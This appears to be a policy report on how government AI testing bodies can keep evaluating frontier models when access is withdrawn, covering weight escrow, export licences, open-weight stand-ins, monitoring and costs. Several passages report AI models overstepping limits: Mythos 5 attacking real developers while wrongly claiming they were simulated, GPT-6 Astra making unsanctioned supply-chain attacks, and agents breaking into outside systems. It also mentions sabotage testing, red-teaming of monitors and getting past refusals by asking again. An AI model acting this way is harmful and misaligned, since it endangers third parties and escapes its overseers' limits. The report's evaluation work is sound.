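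Many software escrow deposits are incomplete. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed more input from the programmers. The company's *Escrow verification services FAQ* puts the incomplete share at over 76% and says 38% of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions. Iron Mountain sold verification, so it had a reason to stress the problem, and customers may have sent in the deposits that worried them most. Independent figures on how often customers get software working after it is released from escrow are hard to find.

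Even a complete deposit can be hard to use. In Out-Law News' *Nearly half of top UK firms do not use software escrow*, the software lawyer Charles Park said that "bad programming would make a mockery of quite a few escrow arrangements". More than half of the companies that NCC Group asked about recent escrow releases had hired programmers from the failed supplier. A testing body could not do this during an export dispute, because Anthropic's engineers would still work for Anthropic and the order might forbid them to help.

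### What a model deposit would contain

The weights alone would not reproduce the product that customers use.

| Item | What the developer deposits | Why testers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The released version, a helpful-only version, and any snapshots that testers have already used | To measure full capability and repeat earlier tests |
| Serving software | The programs that load and run the weights, with their exact settings | Different settings can change the answers |
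| Safeguards | Filters, hidden instructions, and rules for diverting requests | To test the product with its protections on and off |
| Tools | Software that lets the model run commands, search and keep notes | Long tasks depend on it |
| Documentation | Installation steps, hardware requirements and known faults | The developer may be unable to answer questions |
| Reference answers | Fixed questions, with the answers and word probabilities from the developer's own service | To check that the copy behaves like the original |

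A deposit of Fable 5 would also have to include the weights of Opus 4.8, because Fable 5's filters pass some requests to that older model. The agreement must give the testing body permission to use everything in the deposit, including software that the developer licenses from other companies.

Iron Mountain sold four levels of verification, which a testing body could adapt for a model:

1. **Inventory.** The agent checks that every listed file is present and matches the digital fingerprint supplied by the developer.
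2. **Rebuild.** Engineers who have never worked for the developer load the model onto empty machines, using only the deposited files and instructions.
3. **Comparison.** They ask the reference questions and compare the word probabilities. Small differences can come from the hardware, but large ones suggest the wrong weights or settings.
4. **Full use.** The testing body runs a complete evaluation, such as a cyber task ten times with the filters on and ten times with them off. It compares the scores with those it obtained through its normal access.

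Every check except the inventory requires someone to decrypt the deposit. The developer could host these checks in its own building, so that no readable copy of the weights leaves its control. The agent would then confirm that the stored file has the same fingerprint as the tested file.

### Splitting the key

A technique called secret sharing divides the key so that neither the agent nor the testing body can open the deposit alone. If the key is 7, for example, the developer draws a sloping line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at 7. It gives the agent one point on the line, (1, 10), and the testing body another, (2, 13), and keeps a third, (3, 16). Lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere, so one holder alone learns nothing about the key. Any two holders can combine their points to find the line, and therefore the key. Real systems apply the same idea to very large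 numbers.

This arrangement lets the agent and the testing body open the deposit together if the developer is insolvent or legally unable to help, but they could also collude to open it early. To guard against this, a developer might insist on two separate agents and require three of four shares to open it.

The US government might ask to hold a share of the key that is required every time the deposit is opened. It could then veto any opening, so the deposit would still work after an insolvency but not during an export order. Splitting the key also protects the weights only until the deposit is opened. After that, the testing body has a working copy, and the developer must rely on the security of the building that holds it.

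### Release conditions for a testing body

The standard release conditions in software escrow contracts would not have covered either interruption in 2026, because Anthropic was solvent and still maintaining its models. A testing body needs conditions that are based on access and that the escrow agent can confirm without judging anyone's motives. The limits below are illustrative.

| Condition | How the agent confirms it | When it would have applied in 2026 |
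|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | A court record | Never |
| Suspended access | Automated requests from the testing body's account fail for 14 days | 26 June, if AISI lost access on 12 June |
| New model withheld | The model has been on sale for 14 days and the testing body has not received it | 15 September, for Mythos 5.1 |
| Incident under investigation | A named authority gives notice, and the developer does not supply the exact version within five working days | Possibly after the July incidents |
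| Retirement | The developer stops running a version that testers still need | Depends on the version |

The dates assume that the law allowed a release. In June, the testing body would have gained only four days before the controls ended. If the developer also had ten days to object, the release would have come on 6 July, after Fable 5 had returned. For Mythos 5.1, the testing body would have gained 26 days before the reported reversal, but only if the deposit already contained that model.

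A testing body could instead accept a longer waiting period if an independent expert had to settle any objection within, say, three working days. Few developers would agree to a very short waiting period, because an ordinary technical fault could then trigger a release. Developers would also want to exclude suspensions caused by the testing body's own breach of contract, and to require that body to delete its copy of the weights once normal access returned.

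### The export-licence problem

Releasing weights to a foreign government can require an American export licence. If the weights are held in the United States, an order like the one in June would forbid the escrow agent to release them, so the deposit would fail in the case that worries middle powers most. It would still be useful after an insolvency or during an investigation, provided no export restriction applied at the time.

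Moving the deposit to London only partly solves this. Under BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, the developer could store encrypted weights there without this counting as an export, but only if it gives no third party the means to decrypt them.

The regulation does not mention split keys. A developer could argue that a single share is not a means of decryption, since it reveals nothing. That argument becomes weak if the agent and AISI both hold shares in London, because together they could open the deposit. The exemption from licensing would be safest to rely on if one essential share stayed in the United States, but that arrangement is also the easiest for Washington to block, because an American order could prevent the share from being released.

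An agent in London might be physically able to release the deposit anyway. But the June letter covered transfers within a foreign country, and an agent with American customers would probably not take the risk.

The remedy is a licence that the US government approves before any dispute. It would have to settle at least six points:

- **Items.** It should name both the model and its weights. Mayer Brown notes that the January 2025 rule controlled weights, while the June letter appeared to control the models themselves. The licence should also cover the serving software, safeguards and later versions.
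- **People.** It should list the agent, the holders of key shares and the testing body, including their staff of any nationality.
- **Activities.** It should allow storage, verification, combining the shares, transfer to the testing body and use for evaluation.
- **Release.** The agent should need no further approval once an agreed condition occurs.
- **Later orders.** A new export order on the same model should leave the licence in force. Without this term, the licence could lapse on the day the testing body needed it.
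- **Security.** It should set standards for the building, ban onward transfers and fix a date for deletion.

The term on later orders is the hardest to obtain, because Washington would have to agree to limit its own powers in an emergency. American officials might more readily accept a licence that covered insolvency and incident investigations but excluded their own export orders. Such a licence would not have helped in June, but it would still be useful for investigations.

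American officials have already drafted some of the wording. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, the rescinded January 2025 rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Officials would have reviewed licence applications for allied destinations, including Britain, Canada and Australia, with a presumption of approval. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes an exception that let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries export these weights without applying for a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The exemption of 26 June 2026 is a weaker precedent for escrow, because it restored partners' use of Mythos 5 but did not give them the weights.

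### The nearest commercial promises

Cloud companies have made the closest comparable promises. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. In February 2026 it still described the Swiss back-up as a future plan (Microsoft, 2026). Two months later, *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026) reported on the company's progress without mentioning the back-up.

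One part of the plan has gone further. TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* reports that Delos Cloud, a German subsidiary of the software company SAP, gained the right to use Microsoft's cloud code in emergencies. The right applies if a non-European government restricts Microsoft's services to particular European customers. Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) adds that the agreement covers Delos's government clients and that the emergencies include sanctions.

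Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a similar arrangement within its own organisation. The Stack reports that authorised AWS staff living in the EU will have independent access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain its European cloud. AWS's *Design goals* says this cloud should be able to run indefinitely if a crisis cuts it off from the rest of the company.

These promises show that large American suppliers will plan openly for a political cut-off when government customers demand it. But they cover the code that runs a cloud, not the weights of a frontier model. As the copyright owner, Microsoft can permit Delos to use its code, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the US government. Nobody has yet tested these arrangements against an American order.

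### How quickly a deposit ages

Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months and refreshes the deposit every six months, on the day of a release. The deposited model is the newest for two months, one release behind for the next two, and two behind for the last two, which averages to one release behind.

| Timing of the deposit | Average releases behind | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of a release | 1 | 2 |
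| On the day of a release, but usable only after a month of verification | 1.5 | 3 |
| Just before a release | 2 | 3 |

The deposited weights fall further behind the latest release during a denial because the refreshes stop. A deposit that was one release behind at the start would be seven behind after a year.

A six-monthly deposit would probably have missed Fable 5. RUSI notes that the June order came three days after the model's launch, and the chance of a six-monthly refresh falling within a given three-day period is less than 2%. Software suppliers typically make deposits every quarter, according to EscrowTech's *Software Escrow Definition & Types Of Escrow*. At that rate, the model in the example would be half a release behind on average and one at worst. Companies that manage internet domain names make deposits much more often, sending their full records every week and the changes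 every day, according to Iron Mountain's *Registry data escrow service*.

A model's weights change only when the developer issues a new version, so the developer should deposit each version before it goes on sale. The developer should also deposit any major change to the safeguards, such as the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 before its return. To save money, the agent could check the inventory of each deposit but run the full test less often.

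Depositing every version matters most for investigating incidents. Under the six-monthly schedule, only one release in three enters escrow, so investigators would have a one-in-three chance of finding the version involved, assuming each was equally likely to cause an incident. The agent should also keep old deposits when new ones arrive. If AISI investigated in 2027 why Mythos 5 targeted real software developers in July 2026, it could not find the answer by testing a later model.

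Old deposits would also help testers compare models. If the April snapshot of Mythos Preview were in escrow and AISI had permission to use it for comparisons, AISI could apply its June sabotage methods to that snapshot and separate the effect of the new methods from the effect of the change in model version. Testers could also use an old model to develop new tests and train staff while waiting to regain access.

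Testers cannot use an old deposit to determine what a withheld model can do, whether its new safeguards work, whether a developer should release it, or how people are misusing the current product. Even a deposit made on launch day would arrive too late for pre-release testing, which AISI lost in September.

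## Testing and monitoring when the model is withheld

A testing body that loses access to a model, and has no hosted copy or escrow deposit, can still do useful work if it has a fallback, meaning a model, partner or method to use when normal access fails. Staff can start testing a stored open-weight model the same day. If the withheld model goes on general sale, they can buy access like any other customer. Another institute may be able to help, though that takes longer to arrange. Staff can also watch for incidents and misuse from outside throughout the interruption.

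### Open-weight models as stand-ins

How well an open-weight model can stand in for a withheld one depends partly on how far it trails the frontier. AISI measured this gap in cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest usually need more than ten years' experience.

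AISI also ran the models on its 32-step network attack and recorded how far they got. It then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

CAISI, the American testing centre, separately tested one of the same models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches AISI's finding on short cyber tasks but puts the model further behind on overall ability. The table combines these results with a later one for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

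| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network attack | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
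| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall set of tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer simulated networks | Mythos 5 | About 4½ months |

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The number of completed steps also does not show whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not adjust its software to maximize their performance. The earlier gap of six to ten months came from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

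### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American testing centres also compared an open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, directly with the strongest closed models. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and before its weights were due for release.

The first part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score measures how far the model gets towards a working attack, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. The second part was AISI's 32-step network attack.

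| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended with the model running its own code | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | None reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The 76.2% average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the two centres could run, and their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

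Kimi K3's single complete attack was significant because only closed models had managed one before. However, the simulated network is an easy target, with no defenders and a planted route through it. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing company Irregular, supports the view that the gap between Kimi K3 and closed models is closing on some long tasks. It reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench test at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve parts of the test in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

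In July AISI warned that its measured gap did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. A December result suggests they have. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new networks with stronger defences than the older ones. The open-weight model matched Mythos 5, though neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while freely available models had become more capable.

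Kimi K3.1 Pro did this even though Moonshot had removed cyber material from its training. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the removal lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would advance the overall frontier of cyber ability (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). If the company keeps to that aim, it will deliberately keep its open-weight models behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

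### What a stand-in can teach testers

Test methods developed on open-weight models transfer well to closed ones. Staff can use an open-weight model to check that a new simulated network works, that the scoring is fair and that the model cannot escape. This also keeps them in practice at low cost. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the 32-step network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.6, a closed model. Testers can also examine an open-weight model's internal calculations and retrain it, which they can rarely do with a closed model.

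For some questions, a stand-in is also the right model to test. A national cyber agency, for example, needs to know what criminals can run without filters, and the best open-weight model is a good guide to that.

Forecasting works less well during a long interruption. AISI could calculate the gap between open-weight and closed models only because it had tested both. If new closed models stopped arriving, it could still test each new open-weight model but would soon have no recent closed results for comparison. The gap also gives defenders time to prepare, because testing a closed model shows which abilities may become freely available some months later. Testing an open-weight model is too late for that warning, since anyone can already download it.

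Tests on another model are not a reliable guide to how the withheld model behaves. After Mythos 5 targeted real software developers in July, AISI's researchers recreated the situation in simulations and tried other models in it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from several companies gave similar results, but the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. A tester using another model could therefore have discovered this kind of failure, but would probably have underestimated its severity in Mythos 5.

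Models from the same company can differ considerably, as Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did in AISI's April sabotage tests. A model from another company in another country is likely to be an even poorer guide to a withheld model.

None of the withheld model's safeguards transfer to an open-weight model. Closed developers can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer impose these measures on everyone who runs it, and users can often undo its refusal training. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's short tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again, but this does not help anyone judge the filters on Fable 5.

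### Political threats to open-weight models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the United States and China can both affect their supply. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, American officials again discussed how to discourage companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists security warnings and restrictions on government purchases among the options. It adds that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the measure the United States used against Huawei. Uko (2026) points out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once people had downloaded the weights.

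American companies disagreed about such restrictions. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter of 22 July, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, that asked the government to keep foreign open-weight models available to American developers. Two days later, a group including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued in a statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. The leading closed-model developers did not sign the statement when it first appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington the same week.

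The administration has so far taken the milder course. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for allegedly copying American models' answers. In November officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) says the rule would cover companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

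A disclosure rule for American companies would not affect a testing body in London. A stricter measure could affect it indirectly, because many people download open-weight models from Hugging Face, an American company, or run them on American cloud services. Like Anthropic in June, those companies might remove a model everywhere rather than separate American users from foreign ones.

China could also stop supplying models. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The draft was still open for public comment, and it was unclear whether the final rules would cover a general-purpose model with strong cyber skills. Woodward and Rogoyski mention that Beijing's view of open releases could also change if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

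For now, China also has diplomatic reasons to share its models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised AI cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia the day after Kimi K3's release. He made the promise through a new Chinese-backed organisation that many see as a rival to American-led efforts. A sudden end to open releases would make that promise less attractive.

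Neither government can delete a copy that a testing body already holds on its own computers. A download link is less dependable because the platform can remove it, and the developer can replace the files or change the licence for later downloads. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights and the means to run them, and to treat the future availability of any particular model as a political question.

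Storing the weights is cheap. Moonshot AI's technical description, *Kimi K3*, gives a format of about four bits per parameter, so the model's weights fit on a single disk. Staff should save the same supporting files that an escrow deposit would contain. They should also keep the licence and have a lawyer confirm that it allows government testing, because *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes it as restrictive.

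Staff should download each leading model as soon as its weights appear. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but planned to publish its weights by 4 November, so for more than a week it was as easy to withdraw as a closed model. A saved copy becomes outdated at the rate described above. If both governments stopped new releases, the stored models would be good for training staff and developing methods, but within a year they would be a poor guide to what attackers with newer models could do.

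### Paid access after release

Testers with only a customer account can test the released product, for example for language-specific harms. AISI does some of its own work on released models. On 28 September, several weeks after GPT-6 Astra's launch, AISI published results from simulations in which the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A tester with a customer account could attempt similar simulations, although filters might interrupt them.

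The filters are the main limit on what testers can learn through paid access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that some filters are disabled for AISI's cyber tests, but an ordinary customer cannot ask for this. When Moonshot AI compared Kimi K3 with Anthropic's Fable 5, it labelled Fable 5's results "w/ fallback" because Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the questions instead. Such scores measure the service customers receive rather than Fable 5's full ability.

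Refusals can mislead testers in a similar way. If a model declines half the questions in a biology test, its score may reflect its caution more than its knowledge. Testers should therefore count refusals, diverted requests and wrong answers separately and publish all three figures, so that readers do not mistake a filtered result for low risk.

Terms of use are another obstacle, because they commonly forbid customers from seeking dangerous instructions or trying to bypass safeguards, and red-teamers have to do both. A developer that monitors its service might mistake a government tester for an attacker and close the account. The simplest remedy is for the developer to agree in writing, while relations are good, that a named account may run safeguard tests even if the testing body later loses its special access. The developer may be willing to do this because the permission covers only a product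 that any attacker could also buy.

Developers can also change what customers can do with a model they already pay for. Zhou describes "preserved thinking", a function Anthropic introduced in October to stop rivals from extracting its models' reasoning. It limits customers' ability to edit a conversation's history. AISI's sabotage test relied on an invented work history, so a tester with an ordinary account might no longer be able to run it properly unless Anthropic made an exception.

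Some models never go on general sale, so paid access is least useful for the models governments most want to test. For example, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in its Project Glasswing, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) notes.

### Help from other institutes

Another institute may still have access to the withheld model and could share anything from its methods to the model itself. Agreements between institutes differ in how much of this they cover.

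Institutes already share methods widely. Their international network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on best practice, and in 2025 its members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents for fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. AISI also publishes many of its tools. Transect helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test, and optstop shows when repeating a test will add little. A testing body that has lost access to its models can still use these methods and tools, but it needs other models to run them on.

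Results are harder to share. The British agreement with Australia covers "research findings", but these may not include unpublished results on a particular model. The developer may have supplied the model under terms that keep the results confidential, and a partner may not want foreign officials to see a method for attacking its own networks. Test transcripts are even more sensitive because they may contain working attack code that a government could try to treat as controlled technology.

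The nearest precedent for sharing models is a British-American agreement of April 2024, which covered joint testing, shared access to models, and exchanges of research and staff. The two countries' institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases later that year. But the agreement did not prevent the White House's request of September 2026. The institutes had jointly tested Kimi K3 only two months before that request, so they could still cooperate on a Chinese model around the time their governments were in dispute over American models.

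A middle power without access could instead send its tests to a partner with access. For example, a Dutch institute might write questions about attacks on Dutch flood defences and ask AISI to run them. AISI would return the scores without passing on the model or any dangerous answers. The partner would see the questions, the developer might have to consent, and the Dutch staff could not check the transcripts for cheating or refusals. They could include questions whose difficulty they already knew, to check that the scores were plausible. This would work only while AISI had the model, and an order like the one in June would probably cut off both institutes at once.

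Britain's offer to share AISI's expertise with other countries could mean training, methods or help interpreting results. The offer will be more useful during an interruption in model access if Britain says which unpublished results it can share and with whom, and gets the developers' consent in advance. AISI issued a joint statement with Germany in June 2026, so the two governments already have a channel they could use to settle these terms.

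A more ambitious proposal is for middle powers to build their own frontier models together. *Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, argues that they could pool their computers, energy, researchers and data. A small group of countries would start, and others could join once the arrangements worked. Sweden, for instance, might contribute low-carbon electricity and research talent. New techniques for training one model across several data centres would let members combine computers in different countries instead of building one enormous site.

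Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue mainly that members of a partnership could decide how their own models are trained. Testers who get access to a finished foreign model may discover that it is deceptive or reckless, but they cannot change how the developer trains it. Members would also be sure of access to their own models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that a partnership would not automatically put safety first. Europe also has only about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and nobody has yet shown that the newest techniques work at the scale of the largest models.

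As a fallback for testing, the partnership has the same weakness as a national model, because its members still could not examine the American model that their hospitals and banks were using. It would also take years to set up, so it cannot help a testing body through the next interruption in access.

### Monitoring from outside

Developers' public reports of serious incidents provide some information about a withheld model without any testing, and can reveal tendencies that a short test would miss. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic then searched the records of its past cyber tests and, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, found three cases in which its models had got into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic found these cases only through that later search, so even an honest developer's reports can be late and incomplete.

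Laws can make such reports compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In the United States, the president's new AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A testing body elsewhere may not see developers' reports to Washington or Brussels. It should ask for them in any agreement with the host state, because an incident report reveals less about how to copy a model than access would.

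National cyber agencies see misuse from the victims' side. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's coding agent to target about 30 organisations in a spying campaign. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. An agency helping one of the victims might have noticed unusually fast and noisy activity but would have struggled to tell which model was used. Anthropic could tell because it held the account records. It made the campaign public about two months after detecting it.

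There may be no such records for open-weight models, because attackers can run them on their own machines. Reports from victims are then one of the few sources of evidence. A testing body can help its national cyber agency by running the leading open-weight models against simulated networks and recording the traces they leave, which the agency can then look for in real attacks. The testing body can continue this work throughout an interruption because the work requires only stored models.

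Testers can also study the software that people build around models. In 2026 AISI analysed 177,000 AI agent tools to learn what tasks agents were doing. Testers do not need a developer's permission for such work if the tools are public. They can learn, for example, that more agents are gaining the ability to move money, which helps them decide which risks to examine first. This work does not show how a particular model behaves when it uses the tools.

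These methods largely fail when a developer uses a model only inside the company, because there are no customers to report faults, no product to buy and no public misuse to investigate. Yet the model may be more capable than anything on sale and may be helping to write the next model's code. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how companies deploy models, which is where the Hugging Face failure began. The public learned of that failure after the models had reached another company's systems.

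AISI tests early snapshots of models for sabotage and red-teams the monitors that companies run on their internal systems. These are among the few outside checks on how developers use models internally. Both need the developer's cooperation, and testing a stored open-weight model or a product through a customer account cannot replace them. A testing body that loses pre-release access should tell ministers that it can no longer assess the models developers use internally, because ministers could easily assume from its continuing results on public products that it still can.

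## Comparing costs and choosing a combination

No single option keeps every test running through every kind of withdrawal, so a government must combine several within a fixed budget. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for a state without a frontier developer. Independent testing, combined with training for the people who run and adapt models, costs tens of millions of dollars a year. Nationally controlled computers that run models for government and critical infrastructure cost tens to low hundreds of millions. Training frontier models costs billions.

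AISI's £66 million a year, roughly $80–90 million, fits the first estimate, but most testing bodies have far less. Merchant lists C$10 million for Canada's institute and A$7.5 million a year for Australia's. The American centre, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop, a news site covering the US government. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor thinks it needs closer to $100 million. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, plans to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027.

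IFP, a Washington think tank that wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, estimated the cost of the tasks the Trump administration has given the centre. A limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. The second figure is close to AISI's budget, partly because IFP compared its estimates with AISI's staffing. "Tens of millions" is therefore a fair estimate of what serious testing costs, but most governments spend less.

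### Staff cost more than test runs

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security than the institute's earlier networks and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, the older model, needed 42.6 hours and $429.

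Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the runs cost less than two working days of one employee's time. Building the network took five months, and a team of ten would cost about $1.5 million over that period, more than 700 times as much as the runs.

IFP's budget for CAISI has a similar balance. Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million a year, compared with $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. Computing adds only 8% to the cost of staff and overheads. But IFP expects a finished evaluation to last for many years, which looks optimistic. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the Zero Energy network to go unsolved for much longer, but two models solved it the first time AISI tested them. A testing body should budget for replacing its hardest tests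 every year.

Repeated runs can also become expensive. Running a hundred tasks ten times each at $168 per run would cost $168,000 per model, or about $2 million a year for twelve models. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported AISI's warning in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", so a small institute cannot safely save money by stopping runs early.

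### The options side by side

The costs in the table are for a testing body alone, not a whole government. Staff cost $350,000 each a year, as in IFP's estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski value a cluster of 100,000 processors at $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 per processor, though a small buyer may pay more. A hosting centre with 39 staff, the size of the Huawei centre in 2020, would cost about $14 million a year in staff, and computers and a secure building might bring that to $20 million. The other costs and all the set-up times are guesses.

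| Option | Yearly cost | Time to set up | Survives a developer's refusal? | Survives an informal request? | Survives an export order? | Tests it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | Under $1m | Months | Yes, if binding | A little | No | Those the agreement names |
| Agreement with the host state | $1–4m | A year or more | No | Yes | Yes, unless the host state revokes it | All |
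| Compulsory testing law | A few million | Two years or more | Yes | Partly | No | Those the law names |
| Closed model hosted by the testing body | About $20m | One to two years | Yes, for the current version | Yes, for the current version | Yes, while the key lasts | Tests on that version |
| Escrow | $1–2m, plus computers | About a year | If a release condition covers it | If a release condition covers it | Only with a licence agreed in advance | Repeat tests and incident investigations |
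| Stored open-weight models | $2–8m | Months | Yes | Yes | Yes | Method development; tests of what attackers can run |
| Ordinary customer accounts | Under $1m | Days | Only for models on sale | Only for models on sale | No | Language, effects on users, some safeguard tests |
| Help from another institute | Under $1m | Months | If the partner still has access | If the partner still has access | Probably not | Scores, usually without transcripts |
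| National frontier model | Billions | Five years or more | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from new processors | Tests on that model only |

Only an agreement with the host state could keep pre-release tests going under an export order, but it depends on the same government that issues the order. Storing open-weight models is the cheapest protection that works against all three kinds of withdrawal, but it preserves the fewest tests of closed products. Most testing bodies should start with these two options because they complement each other.

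### Estimating how much testing a year's interruptions would cost

A simple formula helps to compare the options. For each kind of withdrawal, multiply how often it happens in a year (f) by how many days it lasts (d) and the share of tests it stops (s). The expected loss (L) is the sum over all kinds:

L = f₁ × d₁ × s₁ + f₂ × d₂ × s₂ + …

The result is the number of full days of testing that a body would lose in an average year.

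The earlier worked example had eight tests. If a stopped test counts as one lost test and a degraded test as half, losing pre-release access removes the equivalent of four tests, or 50%. Losing all access removes the equivalent of 7.5 tests, or 94%. If half the programme concerns one developer, which is a guess, losing access to that developer's models alone removes 47%.

| Kind of withdrawal | Times a year | Days | Share of tests stopped | Days of testing lost |
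|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on one developer | 1, as in 2026 | 19, as for Fable 5 | 47% | 9 |
| Informal request to withhold new models | 1, as in 2026 | 40, as for Mythos 5.1 | 50% | 20 |
| Complete cut-off by the host state | 0.05 (guess) | 365 (guess) | 94% | 17 |
| Commercial or technical suspension by one developer | 0.5 (guess) | 10 (guess) | 47% | 2 |
| Total | | | | 48 |

A loss of 48 days is about 13% of the year, but the total depends heavily on the assumptions.

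| Changed assumption | Days of testing lost |
|---|---|
| Export orders and informal requests each come once in five years | 25 |
| An informal request lasts 17 days, the time between the press reports | 37 |
| An informal request lasts 93 days, like ENISA's wait | 75 |
| A complete cut-off never happens | 31 |
| A complete cut-off comes once in ten years, not once in twenty | 65 |

The first change matters because 2026 may have been an unusual year. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the June order could be a one-off, and that American developers have a growing commercial interest in keeping their foreign customers. But they expect governments that have shown a power works to use it again. A planner who disagrees can use the lower figure.

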